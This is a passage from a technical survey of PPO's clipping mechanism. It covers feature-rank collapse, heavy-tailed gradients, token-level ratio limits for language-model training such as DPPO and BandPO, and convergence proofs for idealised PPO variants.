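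The experiments used PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. The Atari runs used 4, 6 or 8 epochs per batch, while the robot runs used 10, 15 or 20 and tested two kinds of network. The rank fell on five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and network. More epochs made it fall faster. Performance eventually collapsed on three games and three robots.

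Extra epochs made PPO collapse sooner, but it also collapsed with the standard four epochs on the game Phoenix when training lasted 200 million steps. These runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas the original Atari settings reduced it to zero, so runs with those settings may be less likely to collapse.

On Atari, almost all the neurons in the collapsed network's last hidden layer output zero in every state. The action probabilities therefore depended almost entirely on a set of constants, and the policy acted almost at random. This is the opposite of the more familiar failure in which a policy commits too early to one action. The critic's features were often still in good condition when the policy collapsed, although in the sparse-reward game Gravitar they deteriorated first.

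The policies did not recover. To measure plasticity, Moalla and colleagues trained saved copies of each network to imitate a randomly initialised network. Around the time of the collapse, the policy networks became much worse at this task, and their gains on PPO's objective from each batch kept shrinking.

As the features deteriorated, clipping became less effective at slowing such a drastic change. Among samples whose ratios had fallen below 1 − ε, the average ratio was much lower when the rank was very low. With healthy features, there was no clear link between rank and ratio.

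The explanation builds on a theorem by Wang and colleagues that updates from other samples can push a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range. In a healthy network, an update for one state may barely affect the policy in another. If only one neuron still works, every state's update changes the same few weights, so clipping one sample does not stop the others from moving its ratio.

Shared weights can also lower a good action's probability. Suppose the same action is good in two states and starts with a probability of 0.5 in each. The one working neuron has a value of 1 in the first state and −½ in the second, so raising the action's probability in one state lowers it in the other. The first state has the stronger gradient, so the action's probability rises there until the ratio reaches 1.2. By then the ratio in the second state is 0.90, so the action has lost a tenth of its probability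 there, although both samples had positive advantages.

Moalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Their method, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty for changing the inputs to the hidden neurons:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,\lVert \phi_\theta(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert^2\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of values that enter the last hidden layer's activation function. One version covers the earlier layers too. The penalty kept more neurons working, raised the rank and brought the ratios closer to the clip range. PPO no longer collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame in 15 runs each, and its best scores rose slightly. Moalla and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength beyond choosing a power of ten.

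Other remedies were less reliable. Sharing hidden layers between the policy and critic helped on those two games but ruined performance on Gravitar. On Phoenix, randomly hiding 90% of the rewards made sharing harmful instead of helpful. Resetting Adam's moment estimates after each batch improved the features on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse.

PFO's success suggests that protecting the features protects the policy, but it does not show that clipping started the decline. Changing ε sped up or delayed the collapse with no consistent pattern, whereas adding epochs consistently sped it up. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. They also tested fairly small networks without normalisation layers, which are a common way to preserve plasticity.

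Algorithms without clipping lose plasticity too. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) studied plasticity loss in three algorithms that learn from stored data. Weighting the samples by age improved their aggregate scores by 14% to 30%. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic on three simulated bodies with noisy sensors. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew as the noise increased.

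In their hardest settings, though, the main problem was runaway value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) makes a similar distinction for soft actor-critic. A fall in rank is therefore a warning sign, but its seriousness depends on the algorithm. The permanent collapse in Moalla and colleagues' PPO runs need not occur elsewhere.

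### A few samples that dominate the gradient

*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) found a different source of instability on eight simulated control tasks. PPO's gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, so a handful of samples can mostly determine the average over a minibatch.

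At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the ratios cannot cause the extreme gradients there. Garg and colleagues traced these to the advantages, especially large negative ones. Dividing the gradients by the advantages removed the heavy tails. The tails grew during training, and they also grew, though more slowly, in A2C, which does not reuse data. This part of the problem therefore affects policy-gradient methods more widely.

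As PPO takes more steps on the same batch, the ratios add extremes of their own. For two Gaussian policies with the same mean, where the new standard deviation σ exceeds the old one, the chance of a ratio above $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2-\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}.$$

A smaller α means heavier tails. If the new policy is 10% wider than the old one, α is about 5.8 and the ratio has a finite variance. Once it is about 41% wider, α is 2 and the variance is infinite. If the new policy is narrower than the old one, the ratio has an upper limit, so its variance is finite.

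To test the effect on learning, Garg and colleagues removed all of PPO's clipping and trained with 10, 20 or 30 epochs per batch. With more epochs, the ratios' tails grew heavier, training became unstable and rewards fell. Yet the average KL divergence between successive policies remained small even at 30 epochs, which is direct evidence that a small average divergence is not enough to keep training stable.

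Clipping the ratio, clipping the critic's value predictions and limiting the gradient norm, all standard in PPO, reduced the extreme gradients caused by data reuse. None of them removes extreme values in the advantages. When Garg and colleagues capped large negative advantages, PPO improved on five of the eight tasks, but they had tuned the cap separately for each task.

Clipping the ratio also protects only partly against outliers, because the clipped objective has no lower bound when the advantage is negative. The most extreme advantages are negative, so clipping doesn't limit some of the samples most likely to dominate a minibatch.

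Garg and colleagues then replaced all three devices with a method from robust statistics. It splits a minibatch into blocks, averages the gradient within each, and takes the geometric median of those averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. A few extreme samples can distort one block's average but hardly move the median. On seven of the eight tasks, this method clearly beat unclipped PPO and came close to the standard version, without surpassing it. Since another way of handling outliers achieved most of clipping's benefit, clipping probably works in large part by handling outliers.

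*Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) also addresses extreme ratios. One of its two algorithms clips the square root of the ratio, and the other penalises a distance based on that square root. On standard control tasks, both made extreme ratios rarer without shrinking the average update to almost nothing, and the clipping algorithm had the best overall scores.

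## Is ratio clipping suited to language models?

A fixed limit on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, and several groups have improved language model training by changing this. How much of the improvement came from better limits alone is harder to determine, because many of the experiments also had a numerical mismatch between two programs, which disturbs ratio clipping in particular.

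### Tokens as actions

When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which every reward is zero until the answer is complete, and then the whole answer gets one score. GRPO has no critic to estimate advantages for individual tokens, so it gives every token the advantage of the whole answer, and an answer of 8,000 tokens becomes 8,000 samples with the same advantage.

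GRPO clips the ratio of each token just as PPO clips the ratio of each robot action, but a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely in any given state. Language-model training also takes fewer gradient steps on each batch. The large experiments by Qi and colleagues took four or eight, compared with 320 in the original robot experiments.

### What one token's ratio measures

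In each state, the total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1|, but a batch usually contains only one token from each state. Clipping therefore compares ε with a one-sample estimate of that average. Qi and colleagues argue that this estimate is too noisy when the vocabulary is large.

Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers all the others proportionally. The distance between the policies is 0.0099, so |r − 1| averages 0.0198. If the batch contains the rare token, |r − 1| is 99, which is 5,000 times too large. If it contains any other token, |r − 1| is about 0.0099, half the correct value.

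Qi and colleagues compare this rare token with a very common one.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 | Yes |

Clipping removes the rare token's gradient if its advantage is positive, but lets the common token's update continue if its advantage is negative, even though the common token's probability has already changed 19 times as much in absolute terms.

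The cause is how language models produce probabilities. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising a rare token's logit by 0.25 multiplies its probability by about 1.28, which is past the usual clipping limit. The same increase raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.92, a ratio of only 1.02. Robot policies also sample one action per state, but when the mean of a Gaussian policy moves by a given number of standard deviations, the ratios have the same spread in every state, so a fixed ε has much the same effect everywhere.

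Language models sample low-probability tokens often enough for this to matter. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, had a probability of 0.01 or less. In training runs by Qi and colleagues, most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. They also listed the words that GRPO clipped most often, which include "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", and concluded that clipping blocks tokens needed for reasoning. The lists also include "the" and the comma, so they are weak evidence unless compared with how often each token occurs.

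A direct test by Qi and colleagues is more convincing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, and the model learned much faster when they switched clipping off only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but then entropy collapsed and reward fell. Removing both worked best, which fits the earlier finding that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

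### What the bounds for finite answers guarantee

TRPO's improvement bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite when there is no discounting. Qi and colleagues derived two replacements for answers of at most $T$ tokens. Let $R$ be an answer's reward, ξ the largest absolute reward, $D$ the largest total variation distance in any state, and $S$ the expected sum of the distances over the tokens of an answer. The surrogate is

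$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big],$$

and the gain in expected reward satisfies both

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - 2\xi T(T-1)D^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - 4\xi S.$$

In the proof, the exact gain is a sum over token positions. The term for position $t$ is the average of $R(r_t - 1)$ times the product of all later ratios, and the surrogate replaces that product with 1. The average of $|r_t - 1|$ is at most $2D$. Replacing the product causes an average error of at most $2(T-t)D$, because distances add up over the remaining tokens. Multiplying these bounds and summing over positions gives $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$. For the penalty of $4\xi S$, the proof instead uses the fact that total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

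The surrogate itself is at most $2\xi S$, and $S$ is at most $TD$. The bound with $D^2$ can therefore certify a gain only if

$$2\xi TD > 2\xi T(T-1)D^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D < \frac{1}{T-1}.$$

The limit is about 0.000125 for 8,000 tokens and about 0.00006 for 16,384, the length of the longest answers in these experiments. Qi and colleagues train with thresholds that allow a single token's probability to change by 0.15 or 0.2, more than a thousand times as much.

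The bound with $S$ can never guarantee a gain, because its right-hand side is at most $2\xi S - 4\xi S = -2\xi S$. It doesn't usefully limit losses either. Expected reward cannot change by more than $2\xi$ times the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers, and a lemma in the same paper shows that this distance is at most $S$, so the loss can never exceed $2\xi S$ anyway. Qi and colleagues recommend this bound for long answers because its penalty does not grow with $T^2$. But whenever its penalty is the smaller of the two, neither bound guarantees a gain or usefully limits the loss.

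These results give a reason to measure policy changes by total variation distance, but they do not show that any threshold used in practice is safe.

### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided rule but sets the threshold on divergence instead of on the ratio. It removes a token's gradient if the ratio has already moved in the direction the token's advantage favours and the estimated divergence between the two policies in that state exceeds a threshold δ.

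Storing all 100,000 probabilities for every state would take too much memory, so the standard version treats the choice as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|. A KL version uses the same two outcomes. Both underestimate the true divergence when probability shifts among the other tokens.

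At δ = 0.05, the KL version and Li and colleagues' BandPO set the same limits. Both solve the equation that trust region-guided PPO introduced for control tasks in 2019. The table shows where each rule stops pushing a token's probability further.

| Rule | Good token at 0.0001 rises to | Good token at 0.5 rises to | Bad token at 0.99 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.000128 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
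| Change in probability up to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Two-outcome KL up to 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The rules nearly agree for a token with probability 0.5 and differ greatly for a rare one. Qi and colleagues criticise ratio clipping for allowing a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but the last column shows that a limit of 0.2 on the change in probability allows it too. This limit is never stricter than ratio clipping for a token with a negative advantage, because 20% of the old probability is never more than 0.2. Four of the five large experiments used this limit for the total variation version. That version's success in those experiments must come mainly from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more, since it is hardly stricter than ratio clipping for common ones.

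Noise from using a single token also seems to matter less than originally argued. Qi and colleagues tried a version that compares the 20 most likely tokens, which in one run covered over 99% of the probability. This version performed about as well as the two-outcome version, which uses only the sampled token.

The five large experiments trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. In all five, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit and finished with higher accuracy, measured on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO collapsed in one experiment.

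DPPO also helped when the reward came from a model of human preferences. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which automatically compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

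These figures come from step 150. Later checkpoints received higher rewards from the preference model but did worse on AlpacaEval, so optimising the reward faster is not always an advantage.

### Other repairs for rare tokens

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The effect compounds, so a token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 and rises to its limit in every iteration reaches 0.5 in 35 iterations instead of 47. DAPO also changes how it filters problems and averages the loss, so its total lead over GRPO does not measure the effect of the higher limit alone.

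Li and colleagues did isolate the effect of the limit, and they ran each experiment three times. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 32 answers per problem. "BandPO, loosened" is BandPO with its limits for common tokens raised back to DAPO's.

| Model | Standard clipping | Upper limit 1.28 | BandPO | BandPO, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
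| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

Raising the upper limit helped three of the four models. BandPO added another 0.8 to 3.1 points, but its advantage depends on the threshold. On the 3B model, thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10 gave scores of 20.4 and 20.3, no better than raising the upper limit. The loosened version did slightly worse than BandPO on every model, so stricter limits on common tokens seem to help a little, though DPPO's results show they are not essential.

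On the 3B model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as standard clipping, but different ones. With standard clipping, rare tokens hitting the upper limit made up as much as 60% of clipping in the first 50 steps, while entropy fell rapidly. BandPO reduced their share to almost nothing and ended with an entropy of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for standard clipping.

CISPO avoids the problem by never removing a gradient. It gives each token a weight of min(r, c)A, and Qi and colleagues set the cap c to 3 or 5 in their tests. V-trace, which uses the same weight, was among the worst objectives in Andrychowicz and colleagues' tests on robots. CISPO collapsed in one of the large experiments and in the small stability test, where it collapsed earlier than the same method without the cap. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap again mostly affects rare tokens, which have the most variable ratios.

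Yao and colleagues keep DPPO's limit but replace the sudden cut-off with a smooth penalty. Their method, DRPO, maximises the average of

$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}\,(r-1)^2.$$

This is the Simple Policy Optimization penalty multiplied by the token's old probability. If a token's probability has risen when its advantage is positive, or fallen when its advantage is negative, DRPO multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by 1 − |π − π_old|/δ, which turns negative once the change exceeds δ. If the probability has moved the other way, the factor is 1 + |π − π_old|/δ. Because a probability cannot change by more than 1, the factor stays bounded even for the rarest tokens.

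DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six set-ups, with models ranging from 1.5B to 35B parameters. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the pull back towards the limit. However, they give the threshold δ in these runs as 12.5. With that value in the formula, the factor could only vary between 0.92 and 1.08, so it would never turn negative. Either 12.5 refers to a coefficient with a different scale, or the pull was absent from these runs.

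### Changes that a token's own ratio misses

Entropy ratio clipping is meant to limit changes in the probabilities of tokens that the batch does not contain. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four tokens whose probabilities change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the batch contains the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and ordinary clipping has no effect, even though the entropy of the distribution has risen from 0.42 to 0.67, a factor of 1.58. Their method keeps ordinary clipping and also removes a token's gradient whenever the entropy in its state has changed by more than 5%.

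Adding this rule to DAPO raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 53.4 to 55.1 for a 1.5B model and from 65.3 to 66.2 for a 7B model. Entropy and gradient size also fluctuated less. But an entropy ratio is a poor measure of distance, because two tokens can swap probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without changing it. And if a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998 and one other token gains the difference, entropy rises by 82%, so the rule would discard the sample even though the probabilities barely changed.

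Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO gives the wrong weights to tokens with positive advantages. The weight in PPO's gradient is rA, so a good token that has already become more likely gets a larger push than one that has become less likely. They attribute falling entropy, repetitive answers and early convergence to these weights, and report that an asymmetric clipping rule prevents these problems. Markowitz and Staley's COPG, a related change for robots, drops r from the weight.

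Another objection is that a single token's ratio doesn't account for the tokens before it, which the new policy might not have written. The exact correction for old data at token $t$ is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to $t$. *EPIC* (2026) clips this product instead, with limits derived from the KL divergence, and reports better reasoning scores than other clipping methods.

Such products vary more as the answer gets longer. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the product typically differs from 1 by a factor of about 1.9 after 1,000 tokens and about 6 after 8,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore widens its limits in proportion to √t. With Qwen3-14B, this method scored an average of 58.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for fixed limits on the same products.

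### Can language models train without clipping?

Some experiments found no benefit from clipping. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed both clipping and ratios from GRPO. Training stayed stable, and the simpler method did better on 17 of 27 tasks. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared a related method with and without clipping on ten benchmarks for each of two models, using one random seed. The clipped version was worse in 14 of the 20 comparisons and better in four.

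Such results depend on how often a program reuses its data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect while the old and new probabilities are identical, so removing it should change nothing when training takes one gradient step per batch. The unclipped surrogate was unreliable where training took several steps per batch. Yao and colleagues found it strong in some set-ups, but its accuracy dropped during training in three of the six, from 0.25 to 0.17 in the worst case. It collapsed in the stability test by Qi and colleagues.

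*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) gives clipping a limited role. The paper treats a whole answer as a single action and proves that a plain policy gradient can need exponentially many steps even when the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six. The probability of the best answer can shrink almost to nothing while the average reward rises. Neither exact gradients nor a KL penalty towards the starting model prevents this.

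To fix this, they use a strong KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the one from the previous iteration. They prove that, in a simplified model where training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, PPO with this penalty and no clipping reaches nearly the highest possible reward with reasonable resources.

Clipping adds a statistical benefit by making the number of answers needed per batch depend only on the chosen limits. Without it, that number depends on how large the ratios become, which nobody can bound in advance for a general network. The result assumes that the optimiser comes close to maximising the clipped objective, which Huang and colleagues do not prove for any particular method. In their analysis, clipping complements the KL penalty but cannot replace it.

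The limits in this theorem are about 0.14 and 7.4, the narrowest guaranteed not to clip the policy the penalty is meant to produce. They apply to the ratio of a whole answer, not of a single token. If each of 8,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio of the whole answer is about 3,000, so the theorem does not justify clipping each token's ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Huang and colleagues describe the step from whole answers to tokens as an open question.

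### Better limits or less numerical noise?

The inference program and the training program can give the same token different probabilities because of rounding and small differences in their code. If the ratio divides the training program's probability by the inference program's, it no longer starts at 1. For a token with a probability of 0.00010 in the inference program and 0.00013 in the training program, the ratio starts at 1.3, so clipping can remove the token's gradient before any learning has taken place.

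Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch between the training and inference programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The ratios were highly volatile for rare tokens, while the differences in probability stayed stable. All the methods in their large experiments, including GRPO, used the inference program's probabilities as the reference. This exposed ratio clipping to noise from the mismatch, so some of DPPO's lead may come from ignoring rounding errors. Recomputing the old probabilities in the training program would have removed this noise from the ratios, but training collapsed when they did so in their stability test.

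The mismatch is especially troublesome in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, because the two programs can choose different subnetworks for the same token. Router replay records the inference program's choices and repeats them in training. DPPO without router replay did better than GRPO and CISPO with it, and improved further when Qi and colleagues added it. Differences in the choice of subnetworks therefore cannot explain all of DPPO's lead.

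Numerical precision also matters. Yao and colleagues ran some experiments with 8-bit numbers, which enlarge the mismatch, and the ratio-based methods often collapsed before reaching reasonable accuracy. Qi and colleagues chose a 16-bit format for their stability test to expose numerical problems. Both comparisons show which method handles the mismatch best, but they may exaggerate the differences that would remain without it.

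No limit on the training program's policy fully solves the problem. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) points out that an update can improve the policy in the training program and still harm it in the inference program, which people use. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), PPO's clipping limits the change since the last update, and a separate rule discards tokens on which the two programs disagree too much.

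The best evidence for the new limits comes from experiments that change only the clipping rule. Li and colleagues did this on four models without a mixture of experts, and accuracy was 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than with standard clipping. Qi and colleagues did it on a 3B model from another family and on several puzzles, and training was usually faster. Neither group removed the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities in these tests, which engineers can do only for certain models and software. If the mismatch were removed, any advantage the new limits kept with several gradient steps per batch would come from how they treat learning rather than rounding errors.

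## When has PPO been proved to find the best policy?

Since 2019, researchers have proved global convergence for several idealised versions of PPO. None of the proofs depends on clipping, and one of the versions does not use it. The proofs show that to reach the best policy, a learner needs above all data from the states that policy visits. The mirror learning theorem also establishes global convergence, but it assumes that each iteration finds an exact maximiser of the objective. The three papers discussed here give more detail on how an algorithm would find its next policy.

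### Why steady improvement may not be enough

Gradient ascent reliably finds the top of a concave function, which is shaped like a dome and has no other flat spots. Expected reward is not concave. Suppose a learner earns 1 point only if it chooses correctly in two rooms in a row, with probability p in the first room and q in the second. The expected reward is pq, which is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Halfway between, when both are 0.5, it is 0.25, but a concave function would be at least 0.5 there.

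The gradient is also misleading near the worst policy. The slope in p is q and the slope in q is p, so at p = q = 0.01 both are only 0.01. If the policy computes its probabilities from logits, the slopes in the logits are even smaller, about 0.0001. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small could stop here, even though almost all the possible improvement remains.

Neural networks add a second difficulty, because expected reward need not be concave in a network's weights even when it is concave in the action probabilities.

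In the second room of the two-room task, the correct choice has an advantage of 0.99, but its gradient is small only because the learner rarely gets there. An algorithm that updated its policy in each room according to the advantages alone would soon learn the correct choice in the second room, which would then make the correct choice in the first room valuable too.

The performance difference identity makes this idea general. For the best policy π* and any other policy π,

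$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

The left side is positive unless π is already optimal. So, with π's action values held fixed, moving π towards the best policy, π*, raises the expected action value, averaged over the states that π* visits. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) call this property one-point monotonicity in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, and use it in place of concavity in their proof.

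### Mirror descent

An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance moved. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a measure that suits the problem. For probabilities, the usual choice is KL divergence. In each state, the new policy then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

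If two actions start out equally likely and have values of 1 and 0, then with β = 1 three updates raise the better one's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. The rule does not depend on how often the policy visits the state. Apart from the direction of the KL divergence, it is the update PPO-KL would make if it could maximise its objective exactly in every state.

The convergence proof tracks the KL divergence from π* to the current policy. Suppose rewards are scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1. In each state, the update rule gives

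$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) \le \text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a)-\pi_k(a)\big)Q_k(a) + \frac{1}{8\beta^2}.$$

Averaged over the best policy's states, the sum in the middle equals 1 − γ times the gap in return between π* and the current policy. A large gap therefore pulls the policy closer to π*. With N actions and a uniform starting policy, the divergence is at most ln N at the outset and it can never fall below zero, so the gaps cannot stay large for long. After K iterations, with β chosen in proportion to √K, the best policy so far satisfies

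$$\min_{k}\,\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2K}}.$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 107/√K after K iterations. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out until about 11,500 iterations, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 1.15 million. The 2017 control runs had 488 iterations. The bound describes the worst case, and it already assumes exact values and a policy that can take any form.

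### PPO-KL with very wide networks

Liu and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks. Their algorithm keeps PPO-KL's objective but measures KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, the reverse of the 2017 version. The penalty coefficient stays fixed at c√K throughout a run of K iterations.

Each iteration trains a critic to estimate Q by temporal-difference learning, which moves each forecast towards the reward plus the discounted forecast for the next step. The mirror descent formula then gives the ideal new policy. A second network learns to reproduce that policy by regression, using states from the current policy and actions drawn uniformly at random. The procedure does not use the probability ratio r.

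The policy network outputs a score for each action, and the program divides the scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The temperature falls as c√K/k. With this schedule, the network's regression target is the plain average of all the critics so far. This keeps the target simple, since the network can usually represent the average of functions it can represent individually. It also means the policy continues to draw on every earlier critic, whereas ordinary PPO discards each critic's estimates along with the batch.

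Very wide networks deal with the second source of non-concavity. In a two-layer network with very many units, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so the output is nearly linear in the weights. Fitting a linear model by least squares is a convex problem, which stochastic gradient descent solves. To keep the network nearly linear, Liu and colleagues train only the first layer and keep its weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. They restart every regression from those values.

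The proof assumes bounded rewards and a finite set of actions. It also assumes that the nearly linear network can represent the true Q function of every policy, and that the data are not concentrated near any plane in the input space. The error terms contain ratios between the best policy's state distribution and the current policy's. If the current policy hardly ever enters a room that the best policy uses, as at the start of the two-room task, these ratios are enormous and the bound is useless.

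Under these assumptions, the best policy found in K iterations approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√K, as in exact mirror descent. But the result requires the policy network's width to grow like K⁶ and the critic's like K², and each regression needs on the order of K³ steps. Ignoring constants, 100 iterations would require a policy network with a trillion units, whereas the policy networks in standard PPO experiments on robots have two layers of 64 units.

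The policy network has to be much wider than the critic because its errors have a larger effect. The algorithm divides the policy network's scores by a falling temperature, which magnifies any errors in them, but divides the critic's values by a larger number, c√K.

Liu and colleagues also derive the best penalty β, which depends on the size of the values and on the total approximation error. Both vary between tasks, and Liu and colleagues offer this as a reason why Schulman and colleagues found β hard to choose. However, the adaptive version of PPO-KL adjusts β during a run, which the theory does not support.

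### Clipped PPO with a table of probabilities

Huang and colleagues rewrote the clipped objective as a hinge loss and were the first to prove that a version of PPO-Clip converges to the best policy. Their simpler theorem covers a policy stored as a table, with one probability for each action in each state.

In every iteration, the algorithm takes a few mirror descent steps on the clipped objective. For a sampled action, the proof uses only the sign of the advantage. With step size η, the first step multiplies the action's probability by

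$$e^{\,\eta/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} \quad\text{or}\quad e^{-\eta/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

depending on the sign, and then rescales all the probabilities in that state to add up to 1. Actions outside the batch keep their proportions to one another.

Such an update cannot lower the value of any state. Before rescaling, it multiplies an action's probability by at least 1 if the action's advantage is positive, and by at most 1 if it is negative. Rescaling does not change the sign of the expected advantage, so the expected advantage is at least zero in every state, which guarantees improvement, as in mirror learning. This condition is weaker than requiring every action's probability to move in the right direction, because rescaling may lower the probability of a good action that the batch missed.

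The values never fall and are bounded above, so they converge, and so do the advantages. Suppose some action has a positive advantage in the limit. Whenever the batch contains this action, the probability of bad actions relative to it falls by at least a fixed factor and never recovers, so their total probability goes to zero. But each such update also raises the good action's probability above a fixed minimum. Since advantages average to zero, the bad actions must then have enough probability to balance it, which contradicts their total probability going to zero. Therefore no action has a positive advantage in the limit, and the policy's values are optimal.

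The theorem gives no convergence rate, and its assumptions remove most of what makes learning hard. It assumes that the advantages are exact, that no batch contains two actions from the same state, and that every action in every state appears in the data infinitely often. A program could meet the second condition by dropping samples.

This last condition is strong for an algorithm that collects its own data. With η = 0.1, a single sample with a negative advantage cuts an action's probability from one in a hundred to less than one in a million. If changes elsewhere later make that action the best choice, the algorithm will probably never sample it. The assumption therefore excludes one of PPO's known failures, in which the policy stops sampling a good action before learning that the action is good.

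The proof does not use clipping, so it holds for any clip range, including an infinite one. It relies on large jumps to keep the good action's probability above its minimum. For example, if a good action has a probability of 0.01, the first step with η = 0.1 raises it to about 0.995, nearly 100 times its old value. Clipping cannot prevent this jump because it cannot affect a first step.

### Clipped PPO with neural networks

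Huang and colleagues name two obstacles to a proof with neural networks. Clipping leaves no simple formula for the new policy, and errors in the critic affect which samples the objective clips. Liu (2026) derived a formula for the objective with a KL penalty, but too late to be used in this proof.

Their solution is to separate the search for a better policy from the training of the network. In each sampled state, the program takes n mirror descent steps on the clipped objective, treating the action probabilities as free numbers. This produces a target policy

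$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\,C(s,a)\,A(s,a)},$$

where C(s,a) is η times the number of steps in which the action was not clipped. A very wide network then learns the target by regression on uniformly chosen actions, as in the 2019 proof, and the assumptions about networks and data are much the same.

The first step is never clipped, so C lies between η and nη. With η = 1/√K, the theorem states that

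$$\min_k\,\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big) \le \frac{\ln N + n^2(2\psi + B) + O(1)}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}},$$

where B depends on the size of the network's outputs and ψ measures how badly the current policy's data covers the states and actions of the best one.

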